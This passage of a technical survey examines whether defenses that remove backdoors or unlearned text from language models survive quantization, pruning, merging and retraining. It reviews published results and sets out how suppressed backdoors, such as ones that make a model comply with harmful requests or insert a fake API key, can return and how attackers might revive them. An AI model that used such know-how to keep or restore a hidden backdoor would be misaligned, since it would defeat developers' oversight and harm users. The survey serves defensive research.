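Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, and a defense moved a weight from 0.32 in the backdoored model to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the defense's change. If this happened to every weight the defense changed, the quantized defended model would be identical to the quantized backdoored one, and would produce the payload if the backdoor survived the rounding.

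More bits make the step finer. A step of 0.1 at 4 bits becomes 0.00625 at 8 bits, so the two weights round to about 0.319 and 0.338, which preserves nearly all of the difference between them.

How far a weight must move to change its rounded value depends on where it starts. Going from 0.34 to 0.36 changes the rounded value, because the boundary is at 0.35, but going from 0.26 to 0.34 does not. *QUAIL* (2026) describes changes smaller than half a step as lost, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) treats half a step as enough to change the rounded value. Both rules fit a weight that starts exactly on a multiple of the step. For other weights, only a change of a full step is certain to change the rounded value.

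A defense can survive rounding even if most weights round to the same values as they did before the defense. Suppose the defense raises 1,000 weights by 0.02 each, and the weights are then rounded to the nearest 0.1. If they are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, about 200 of them cross a boundary, and each of those rounds to a value 0.1 higher. The total rise after rounding is about 20, the same as before rounding.

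Rounding also adds an error to every weight, and these errors can be much larger than the defense's own changes. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) therefore studies how well unlearning tolerates small disturbances. Its method makes forgetting hold over a broader region around the unlearned weights, so that rounding errors are less likely to push the model out of it. To check whether this fragility explains a backdoor's return, a tester could add random noise as large as the rounding errors to the defended model's weights. If the noise also brought the payload back, the defense was fragile in general, and rounding had not specifically erased its changes.

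### Unlearned text that returns at 4 bits

The best-known measurements are by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They made language models unlearn either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized the models without further training. They used two families of unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the text less likely, while negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text as an answer to avoid. With each, they protected the model's other abilities by either also training it on material it was meant to retain or keeping its output probabilities on that material close to the original model's.

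The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 4-bit | Books, full precision | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the text | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the text | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, matched probabilities | 14.1 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
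| NPO, continued training | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO, matched probabilities | 16.6 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 70.9 |

On the news articles, three of the four unlearned models scored within one point of the quantized original, as the rounding account predicts. On the books, three of the four recovered most of the original's score, but gradient ascent with continued training rose to only 17.9, not far above the model that had never trained on the books. At 8 bits, all the unlearned models stayed within 1.2 points of their full-precision scores. GPTQ and AWQ, which are more elaborate 4-bit methods, gave much the same results on the news articles as simple rounding.

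Zhang and colleagues report that retained knowledge rose from 21% to 83%, averaged over the methods with constraints. The 83% needs to be compared with the result for a model that never trained on the text. Their example of 89% for one method on the books matches that method's score of 75.6 divided by the quantized original model's 85.3. By the same calculation, a quantized model that never trained on the books would count as retaining 16%, and one that never trained on the news articles would count as retaining 54%. The results for the books are therefore much stronger evidence that lost text came back.

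The size of the weight changes seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues unlearned the books again with a larger learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most relevant to the text. Quantization then no longer raised the verbatim score for any of the four methods.

### Replications and contrary results

*QUAIL* also found that 4-bit quantization restored unlearned knowledge, with recovery above 80% in some settings. Larger surveys suggest that such recovery is not typical of every kind of unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) quantized about 400 unlearned models to 4 bits and scored how stable each measure of forgetting was, where 1 means that quantization revealed no additional knowledge. The measure based on generated text scored 0.93, with no general jump after quantization. The measure based on the probability of the forgotten answer scored 0.60, which suggests that quantization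 often made that answer more probable without making the model write it.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, ran a similar test on 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Quantizing to 4 bits left most of their measures of memorized answers stable but lowered many scores for generated text. They point out that a score can fall simply because rounding damaged the model's writing, so the drop shouldn't count as better forgetting. A backdoor's ASR likewise falls if the model can no longer write anything, including the payload.

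Learning rates may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard unlearning benchmarks used peak rates of 0.00001 or less. Lee and colleagues used rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for seven of their eight methods, and up to 0.0003 for the other. They also used a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels. Their models had to forget facts about invented authors, which may differ from forgetting whole novels.

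Some newer unlearning methods withstand quantization better. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) makes large changes to a small subset of the weights, which rounding should be less likely to erase. Quantizing to 4 bits left forgetting unchanged on Gemma-7B, strengthened it on Qwen2-7B and weakened it slightly on Llama-2-7B. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned knowledge at 4 or 8 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), quantizing to 4 bits raised the score for knowledge of the news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8 and lowered the score for the books by 5.4. Zhang and colleagues measured 36.0 for a quantized model that never trained on the articles, so the rise to 28.8 doesn't show that the unlearned facts returned.

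*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) tested whether unlearning works better before or after compression in Llama-3-8B. The test used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. With 4-bit AWQ quantization, models treated with the two better unlearning methods scored about 24% and 27–28% in either order, so quantization restored almost no knowledge that this test could detect. The order mattered more with other combinations of methods, and unlearning usually worked better before compression. A developer therefore can't assume that defending a model after compressing it will work.

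### Pruning away a correction

The simplest kind of pruning sets a model's smallest weights to zero. If a backdoored model has a weight of 0 and the defense changes it to −0.03 to counteract the payload, pruning every weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude restores the original zero. This removes the correction but leaves a backdoor that depends on larger weights in place.

Wanda, a common pruning method, also considers how large a weight's inputs usually are on sample text. A weight that matters only when the trigger is present may receive almost no input on ordinary prompts, so Wanda could delete it whether it carries the backdoor or the correction.

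One clear measurement comes from unlearning. *TRACE* (2026) used Wanda to prune a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned text with NPO, and measured perplexity on that text. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns the text higher probability.

| Weights pruned | Perplexity on the unlearned text |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.07 |
| 10% | 17.50 |
| 30% | 13.58 |
| 50% | 5.07 |

Pruning half of a model's weights normally makes text harder to predict, so the fall in perplexity to 5.07 is good evidence that pruning undid much of the unlearning. It is weaker evidence that the model's memorization of the text returned, because unlearning may have made the text unusually hard to predict, and pruning may only have made it as predictable as similar text. To check, a tester would need to prune a model that had never trained on the text and measure its perplexity on that text.

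A tester with access to the weights can also prune the correction specifically. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a test that deletes the neurons that contribute only to unlearning and checks whether the lost knowledge returns. A tester could use the same method to look for a suppressed backdoor. Ordinary pruning is a milder test because it removes such neurons only by chance.

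### Merging with a relative that still has the backdoor

The simplest way to merge a defended model with a related model is to average their weights. If the related model is the backdoored model, this is the interpolation that Min and colleagues used as a test, and an equal average moves the defended model's weights halfway back to the backdoored ones. If the related model was fine-tuned from the backdoored model, the merge also brings in changes from that fine-tuning.

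*Model Merging* (2026) describes merging a fine-tuned model with its base to recover skills lost in fine-tuning. If a defense made a model less capable, a developer might likewise merge it with the version from before the defense, particularly if they didn't know why someone had fine-tuned it. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged language models retained more of their base model's knowledge when the merge kept them closer to the base. If the base has a backdoor, a merge that preserves more of its knowledge may also preserve the backdoor.

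Merging does not always restore what a model lost in fine-tuning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) merged the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model and recovered little of what the coding model had forgotten, perhaps because the two sets of weights had drifted too far apart. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025), a vision-language study, made one model forget ships and another forget airplanes, then merged them. The merged model had forgotten both.

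According to *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025), merging tends to preserve knowledge that the models share and to interfere with knowledge that only one of them has. If a defended model is merged with a related model that still has the backdoor, a suppressed backdoor might count as shared, because most of its mechanism remains in both models. If the defense had removed the backdoor, only the related model would have it, and merging would be more likely to weaken it. Nobody has tested this prediction on a defended model.

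### When these steps weaken a backdoor

Several researchers use the same operations as defenses. Li and colleagues' 2024 benchmark includes 4-bit quantization and the pruning method Wanda among its methods for removing backdoors, on the assumption that a backdoor may depend on fine numerical detail or on weights that the model rarely uses for ordinary text. Results on language models with working backdoors give this assumption only limited support.

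*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* tested both on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. The table shows the percentage of requests they complied with.

| Backdoor | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, 4-bit | Trigger, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.4 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| Long trigger | 1.4 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 85.6 |
| JailbreakLoRA, gradient version | 53.4 | 42.3 | 13.9 | 38.0 |
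| JailbreakLoRA, loss version | 98.1 | 97.6 | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| The paper's own attack | 1.4 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

Quantization caused a large drop in only one row. That model complied more often without the trigger than with it, so quantization probably didn't weaken a link between trigger and payload. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) also found that quantization barely reduced the ASR of its backdoors. In image classifiers, *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) measured an ASR above 90% at both 8 and 4 bits. One detection method that found the backdoors at full precision missed them at 8 bits, so quantizing a model can also make it harder to check for backdoors.

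Pruning with Wanda reduced the ASR of a publicly released sleeper agent built on Mistral-7B from 93.2% to zero. The table for that comparison doesn't report the pruned model's general ability, so the drop could come from damage to the model. For the paper's own backdoor, pruning 30% of the weights left ASR at 98.1%. Pruning 50% reduced it to 0.9%, but the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, also fell from 47.2 to 21.8.

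*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for vision-language models: quantization either left the backdoor intact or ruined the model's answers to clean inputs. The number of bits did not reliably predict which would happen. One backdoor in PaliGemma kept an ASR of 0.96 at 4 bits but stopped working at 8 bits.

Merging has a better record. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) weakened backdoors by merging the affected language models with others of the same architecture that did the same kind of task. *Lethe* (2025) fine-tunes a clean model and merges it with the backdoored one. *BadJudge* (2025) attributes the benefit to dilution, since the backdoor has less effect when the compromised weights make up a smaller share of the average. But *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) found that a standard merge of a clean and a backdoored model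 can keep the backdoor along with both models' ordinary skills.

Diluting a backdoor by merging the model with a clean one may also only suppress it. In the two-number model of a detector and a link, averaging with a clean model halves both numbers, and the output drops from 1 to 0.25. Retraining on triggered examples then brings the output back above 0.89 in 8 steps, whereas it would take 10 steps if a defense had cut the link completely and left the detector alone.

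### What decides the direction

The outcome of quantization depends on the size of the change that planted the backdoor and the size of the change the defense made. The table shows a single weight in three cases, again with a step of 0.1.

| Original | Backdoored | Defended | After rounding, in the same order | Result for the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | Same as backdoored |
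| 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Same as all the others |
| 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | Same as original |

Quantizing a defended model is dangerous when the backdoor's change to the weights is large enough to survive rounding but the defense's change is not. The high attack success rates at 4 bits suggest that planted backdoors often survive, so the risk depends largely on how far the defense moved the weights. If rounding erases both changes, quantization alone would have weakened the backdoor.

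The effect of quantization also depends on which weights a developer rounds. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) proposes compressing only the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, to protect against backdoors planted during fine-tuning. The rounding step then depends on the size of that difference rather than on the much larger weights. Similarly, if a defense is a separate adapter, a developer can quantize the main weights and leave the adapter at full precision. This preserves the adapter's correction, although quantization slightly changes the model it corrects.

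An attacker can design a model to misbehave only after someone quantizes it. This is a separate problem, because quantization itself acts as the trigger. *ReQOR* (2026) tries to repair such models.

A direct test on a defended language model would take little compute, since none of these steps needs training. The tester would apply the same quantization, pruning or merge to the backdoored, defended and reference models, then measure ASR and ordinary performance on each. If ASR was low even in the compressed backdoored model, the tester would learn little about the defense, because compression alone had disabled the payload.

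Kim and colleagues' direction edit makes the product $b^{\top}W^{\star}$ exactly zero, and rounding would move it slightly away from zero. The edit also spreads its change over many weights, so most of them may round to their old values while the total effect survives. The edit's low ASR at full precision doesn't show which of these matters more, so a developer who plans to release a 4-bit version would have to measure ASR on that version.

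## Training methods meant to make removal last

An ordinary defense trains a model until the payload stops appearing. After that, triggered examples no longer produce errors for training to correct, even if most of the backdoor is still in the weights. Some newer methods keep targeting the backdoor past that point, while others start from different weights or edit the weights directly.

### Path-Aware Minimization

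Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) for image classifiers, after finding that most defended networks stayed too close to the backdoored one. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so another defense, BTI, first reconstructs an approximate one. PAM then trains on clean pictures and on pictures with the reconstructed trigger, all correctly labeled. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it calculates each update at a point shifted toward the backdoored weights:

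$$\tilde W_i=W_i+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W_i}{\|W_0-W_i\|_2},\qquad W_{i+1}=W_i-\eta\,\nabla L(\tilde W_i).$$

Here $W_0$ is the backdoored network, $W_i$ the current one, $\eta$ the learning rate, $L$ the error on the training pictures, and $\rho$ the step size, which is the distance of the shift. The shifted network may still respond to the trigger when the current one no longer does, so the updates continue.

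In the two-number model of a detector $v$ and a link $w$, PAM weakens the detector even after ordinary fine-tuning has cut the link. At that point $w=0$ and $v=1$, so the output $wv$ is already zero and training that minimizes $(wv)^2$ stops. With $\rho=0.5$, PAM calculates its update at $w=0.5$ and $v=1$, where the gradient is 1 for the link and 0.5 for the detector. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves the link from 0 to −0.1 and the detector from 1 to 0.95.

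If we repeat this until the values settle, $w$ ends near −0.5 and $v$ near 0.86. Ten steps of relearning with $v$ held fixed then bring the output to about 0.71, compared with 0.89 when the defense only cut the link. PAM slows relearning mostly by reversing the link, and the detector keeps most of its strength. The objective only requires the network to ignore the trigger even after a shift of $\rho$ toward the backdoored weights, which it can do with or without losing the detector.

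The table shows results for networks trained with 5% of the pictures poisoned, averaged over trigger types. "Retraining" refers to the five-epoch relearning test on a few triggered pictures.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy, backdoored → PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retraining | ASR after exact purification and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.57% → 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% |
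| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.14% → 92.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.25% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.60% → 87.76% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.83% → 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.10% → 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% |

This is a large improvement on the pruning and fine-tuning defenses, where the ASR recovered to more than 80% in the same kind of test. Min and colleagues' summary slightly overstates the result by putting the average ASR after retraining below 4.5% on all three datasets, since the figure for Tiny ImageNet is clearly higher. The ASR for some triggers also recovered more than the averages suggest. For the invisible pattern that differs from picture to picture, it returned to about 14% on both ResNet-50 and Tiny ImageNet. The exactly purified network reached only 1.9% with the same trigger on Tiny ImageNet, so the trigger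 isn't simply easy to learn.

Clean accuracy can also fall by more than the roughly 2% that Min and colleagues describe in their summary. That figure fits CIFAR-10, but accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell by almost 5 points, about twice as much as with exact purification.

A larger $\rho$ pushes the network further from the backdoored one and lowers its accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the triggers and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack could not choose $\rho$ this way. They suggest choosing $\rho$ so that accuracy on clean pictures stays above a threshold such as 92%. They also found that results changed little once $\rho$ exceeded 0.3, so the separate settings probably explain only a small part of PAM's success.

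The shifted update seems to matter more than the reconstructed triggers, since BTI also trains on reconstructed triggers but without the shift, and its networks relearned the backdoor quickly. But PAM still needs a usable reconstruction, which may be hard to get for a language model, where the trigger could be any phrase or condition. The tables don't show how quickly a PAM network learns a new, unrelated backdoor, so it could resist relearning the old one partly because it learns more slowly in general.

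### Sharpness-aware training

PAM protects against movement in one direction, toward the backdoored weights. Sharpness-aware minimization protects against the worst small movement in any direction:

$$\min_W\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;L(W+\epsilon).$$

At each step, the method finds a nearby point where the error is higher and calculates the update there. This usually takes two gradient calculations per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. PAM needs only one because the direction of the shift is already available.

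The examples in $L$ determine which behavior the method makes durable. The image defense FT-SAM uses only clean pictures, so it stabilizes the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures but doesn't directly train its response to the trigger. In Min and colleagues' relearning tests, backdoors returned quickly after FT-SAM, as they did after the other ordinary defenses.

Sharpness-aware unlearning puts the material to be forgotten into $L$, so the model must still fail to produce it after a small change to its weights. Chongyu Fan and colleagues applied this to language models in 2025 and found that it made unlearned knowledge harder to relearn, but a planted backdoor may behave differently. Applying the method to a backdoor would require the trigger, or a good reconstruction of it, paired with correct answers. Even then, the training only covers weight changes up to size $\rho$, and relearning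 can move the weights further.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights. If $h$ is the activation at some layer and $y$ a good answer to the prompt $x$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,\,h+\delta).$$

The inner search looks for the disturbance $\delta$ that most hinders the good answer, and training then teaches the model to give that answer despite $\delta$. The defender doesn't need the trigger, because $\delta$ can mimic the shift in activations that the trigger would cause.

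The 2024 paper that applied a targeted version of this method to language models reported that it weakened backdoors and, separately, that it made unlearned knowledge harder to relearn. The second result doesn't show that the backdoors also became harder to relearn. They may not have, because the disturbance enters partway through the model. The later layers learn to withstand it, but training puts little pressure on the earlier layers, where the model may detect the trigger, to change. In the two-number model, this would weaken $w$ and leave $v$ mostly unchanged.

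Related methods have had mixed results when measured by attack success rate (ASR) alone. BEEAR searches for a change to the embeddings that brings out bad behavior, then trains the model to behave well under it. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared BEEAR with other defenses on Llama-3-8B. BEEAR left an ASR of 21.6% for a backdoor that needed several triggers at once and 12.8% for one triggered by a topic.

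CROW also disturbs the embeddings, but it trains consecutive layers to keep their activations similar. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it reduced the mean attack success rate from 99.5% to 5.0% on Gemma-3-4B, but only to 63.3% on Qwen3-4B. It also reduced Gemma's capability by 14.8% and raised its rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points. Neither set of results measures relearning.

### Distillation into a new student

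Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights and copies only the teacher's outputs, it can't inherit mechanisms that don't affect those outputs. The teacher's backdoor therefore only needs to be suppressed. As long as the payload never appears in the teacher's answers, the student has no examples to learn it from.

Training a large student from random weights costs a great deal. A cheaper option starts from a partly randomized copy of the teacher:

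$$W_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{teacher}}+\alpha N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of what the teacher had hidden, but also more of its useful abilities, which the student then has to learn again.

Bruce Lee and colleagues tested this on unlearned language models in 2025, calling the method UNDO. On language and arithmetic tasks, the student models resisted relearning about as well as models retrained from scratch without the unwanted material, while using 60–80% of the compute. These experiments again tested knowledge unlearning. The argument should apply at least as well to a backdoor, which affects far fewer outputs than a general ability does, but this still needs to be tested directly.

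Which weights are randomized can matter as much as how many. FST also randomizes part of the network, but it resets only the last layer, and backdoors returned quickly after it was used.

Many defenses described as distillation don't use a new student. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data to make the teacher, then trains the backdoored model to match the teacher's attention patterns, so the student starts with all of the old weights. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that NAD left a mean ASR of 60% on Mistral-7B, 55% on Llama-3-8B and 89% on Qwen2.5-7B. These results are weak evidence about distillation into a new student. The self-distillation that worked well on masked diffusion models also began with a copy of the backdoored model, so the argument for new students doesn't apply to its low ASR either.

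### NEEDLE and edits to the weights

NEEDLE, which Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, edits a backdoor direction $b$ out of the weights without any training. It estimates $b$ from 100 pairs of prompts with and without the known trigger.

Removing $b$ can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, because $b$ overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse them. When Kim and colleagues removed $b$ alone from a Gemma model whose backdoor payload was an insult, the rate of harmful answers rose by 14.0 percentage points. NEEDLE limited the rise to 5.8 points.

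To do this, it finds four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and takes the part of $b$ that lies outside them:

$$u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,\qquad W^{(1)}=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

Because $b^{\top}u=\|u\|^2$, the edited matrix satisfies $b^{\top}W^{(1)}=0$, so its output has no component along the backdoor direction. Because $R^{\top}u=0$, its output along the refusal directions stays the same. NEEDLE applies this edit from layer 12 to layer 34, one layer at a time. Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so NEEDLE also adds a small correction at each layer to keep refusals from drifting.

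The table averages over six backdoors on each model, with 200 triggered prompts per backdoor. Clean fine-tuning and exact purification used 100 examples each. BD-VAX trains its own clean and backdoored models to find suspicious components, then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the resulting model. A negative capability loss means scores rose.

| Defense | Mean ASR, Gemma-3-4B | Mean ASR, Qwen3-4B | Capability loss, Gemma | Capability loss, Qwen |
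|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | 99.08% | n/a | n/a |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.48% | 0.72% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | 65.42% | −0.77% | −2.00% |
| Exact purification | 29.42% | 29.58% | −0.70% | −1.90% |
| CROW | 5.00% | 63.25% | 14.80% | 4.49% |
| BD-VAX | 37.58% | 27.75% | −1.64% | −3.89% |

NEEDLE also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts much less than the other defenses did. It reduced ASR to 0.5% on a 12B Gemma model, and to 5% and 2% on two models whose backdoors had been planted by training all of the weights.

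It did worst on the two backdoors whose payload was a refusal. On Qwen, these still had attack success rates of 11.5% and 15.5%, because the direction it had to remove lay close to the directions NEEDLE protects. Exact purification reduced both rates to 0.5%.

The exact-purification averages are high because of the code backdoors, which inserted a fake API key and kept an ASR of 84–91.5%. These backdoors activate only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a request for code. The purification examples put the trigger before general instructions, which the model mostly answered normally already, so they had little to correct. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, so a fairer comparison would also use triggered coding prompts for exact purification.

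Kim and colleagues call the edit permanent, meaning that it changes the weights and needs no intervention while the model runs. Further training could still undo it, since nothing keeps $b^{\top}W$ at zero during that training.

The edit also has low rank. The change to each attention matrix has rank one, so it is the product of a single column and a single row. The change to each feed-forward matrix, including the correction, has rank five at most. A low-rank adapter of rank 8, the size Kim and colleagues used to plant most of their backdoors, could therefore reverse the whole edit exactly, though training on a few triggered examples might not find that reversal.

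Several of Kim and colleagues' own results suggest that NEEDLE acts mainly on the payload and leaves at least part of the trigger detector in place:

- When they translated the directions into words, the insult backdoors gave mostly insults, such as "stupid" and "idiot". The code backdoors are weaker evidence, because fragments of the trigger "BadMagic" were about as prominent as payload words such as "KEY".
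- A simpler version that estimated the direction at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer, left an ASR of 100% on Gemma. Averaging over the whole answer reduced it to 5.5%.
- After the edit, triggered prompts on one Gemma model still produced slightly different activations from ordinary prompts within the refusal directions.
- NEEDLE leaves the first 11 layers unedited. Editing layers 1 to 22 instead reduced ASR from 3% to zero on one backdoor, but raised the capability loss from 0.21% to 3.45%.

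Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a relearning test or a test with paraphrased or misspelled triggers. NEEDLE might well handle misspelled triggers better than exact purification, which can teach a model to ignore just one string. NEEDLE blocks a direction that leads to the payload, and a misspelled trigger may depend on the same direction. This advantage is only a prediction, because all the ASR figures come from the exact trigger. NEEDLE could easily do worse than exact purification on a relearning test, because a surviving detector would let the model rebuild the rest of the backdoor quickly.

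### Other recent defenses

Recent defenses for language models mostly aim to work without knowledge of the trigger. Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, first plants two more backdoors with known triggers, both with the harmless payload "What can I say". An extra training term pulls the activations for the two known triggers together in the last layer. The unknown trigger's activations tend to cluster with them, and the unknown trigger then produces the harmless payload too. Further training pairs the two known triggers with correct answers, in the hope that the correction spreads to the unknown one.

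Mean ASR fell to 4.41% across three language models when the payload was the word "Aha" before an answer, but a backdoor triggered by sentence structure kept an ASR of 23.07%. The paper reports no relearning test. One would be especially useful here because the first stage works only if the model still recognizes the unknown trigger, and the second stage never trains on that trigger directly.

Chen and colleagues' defense, ProtoPurify, works on the weights. The defender trains many pairs of models, one backdoored and one clean, and averages the differences within each pair into a prototype of what a backdoor does to the weights. The method then splits the suspect model's own weight changes into separate components and shrinks those that resemble the prototype:

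$$\lambda_i^{*}=(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_i.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the strength of a component, and Chen and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1. At 0.9, a tenth of each suspicious component remains, so the method may leave a weakened backdoor by design. In their summary, they report an ASR below 10%, but only 16 of the 40 classification results are that low, and one is 33.1%. All six text generation results are between 6% and 9%.

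ProtoPurify was tested against an attacker who knows about the defense and strengthens the backdoor beforehand. When the attacker strengthened the relevant components by 20%, the attack success rate after the defense averaged 8.6% on one dataset and 11.1% on another. Strengthening them by 50% ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which limits how far such an attacker can go. Someone who retrains the model after the defense doesn't face this limit, and the test doesn't show how quickly they would restore the backdoor.

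*Lethe* merges the suspect model with a clean one trained on less than 10% of the original training data. It also adds harmless explanations of keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. These explanations aren't in the weights, so they protect only people who add them to their prompts. The paper reports reductions in ASR of up to 98% and robustness to attackers who adapt to the defense, but neither result measures how easily a model relearns its backdoor. In a later comparison by Chen and colleagues, who are largely the same researchers, Lethe left one simple backdoor with an ASR of 86% on Llama-3-8B and 83% on Mistral-7B.

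OrthoPurify measures relearning over a range of doses, but on a vision-language model. There is no comparable curve for Locphylax, NEEDLE or PAM on a text-only model.

### Training against simulated relearning

The most direct way to make a defense last is to include relearning in the training. Methods of this kind borrow from meta-learning, which trains a model according to how it will behave after further training. For a backdoor, the objective could be

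$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[P(A(\theta))\big],$$

where $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated relearning attack, $P$ measures how readily that model produces the payload, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts against ordinary performance. The defender runs a short attack on a copy of the model, measures the damage, and changes the original so that the same attack would do less. This is expensive, because every update includes a small training run of its own.

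In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR, a well-known version for language models. It was meant to keep fine-tuning from undoing a model's refusals or its unlearning of hazardous knowledge, not to remove backdoors. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the fine-tuning attack could defeat much of TAR's protection.

The two-number model shows how this can happen. Suppose the defender simulates an attack of 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The defender can pass this test by leaving the detector at $v=1$ and pushing the link to $w=-8$. With $v$ held fixed, the output after 10 steps is $1-9\times0.8^{10}\approx0.03$, so the backdoor is practically gone by that test.

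| Attack | Defended: $w=-8$, $v=1$ | Reference: $w=v=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.1, as in training | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 20 steps at 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 10 steps at 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Doubling either the number of steps or their size restores most of the backdoor in the defended model but very little of it in the reference model. The training made the defended model resist the simulated attack without removing the detector.

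The optimizer can make a similar difference. The reference in the table learns slowly under plain gradient descent because its small gradients produce small steps. Adam rescales the gradients, so it can still take large steps. Ten Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.1 bring the reference to about 0.90, compared with 0.004 for ten steps of plain gradient descent. A defense that worked by shrinking the gradients would therefore look durable against plain gradient descent but might offer almost no protection against Adam.

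Simulated attacks that train on triggered examples don't cover training without the trigger, during which the pirate models' backdoors returned. They also don't cover changes that involve no training, such as rounding, pruning or merging. A defender can simulate several kinds of attack, but each one adds training runs to every update, so the simulated attacks will usually be much shorter and less varied than what a determined person could try on the finished model.

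## What evidence a claim of removal needs

Developers cannot try every attack on a defended model, so when they claim that the backdoor is gone, they should state which attacks and uses the claim covers. The table lists five possible claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Situation it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The known trigger no longer produces the payload | Someone runs the exact model and the original trigger turns up | Measure attack success rate (ASR) on new triggered prompts, with a judge that recognizes reworded payloads |
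| 2. Variants of the trigger don't produce it either | An attacker can choose prompts but can't change the weights | Try variants that worked on the backdoored model, then search for new ones on the defended and reference models |
| 3. The payload stays away after the expected processing and fine-tuning | Honest developers compress or adapt the model | Apply those steps and measure ASR after each, and at intervals during training |
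| 4. The model relearns the backdoor no faster than a reference model | An attacker slips a few triggered examples into someone else's training data | Run the relearning test on both models |
| 5. No backdoor-specific difference remains inside the model | Uses and attacks that nobody has listed | Compare its internals with those of several reference models and intervene on any difference; no finite set of tests can settle it |

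Most published results support only the first claim. For example, Kim and colleagues' 0% ASR on their code payload is evidence about only one trigger, one set of weights and one kind of prompt.

The fourth claim matters for security only against an attacker with limited access. Someone who fully controls the fine-tuning can plant a new backdoor in any model, so they gain little from a head start in restoring an old one. A head start helps an attacker much more if they can get only twenty triggered examples into another developer's dataset, and twenty would restore the old backdoor but have no effect on a clean model. Researchers who use backdoors as stand-ins for hidden goals also need the fourth claim, regardless of how much access an attacker has.

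Only the fifth claim implies all the others. A model that resists relearning the backdoor might still respond to a misspelled trigger or regain the backdoor when quantized to 4 bits, so good relearning results don't replace the second and third tests.

### What a run of zeros proves

Suppose a tester tries $n$ triggered prompts and never sees the payload. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no payloads is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

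$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

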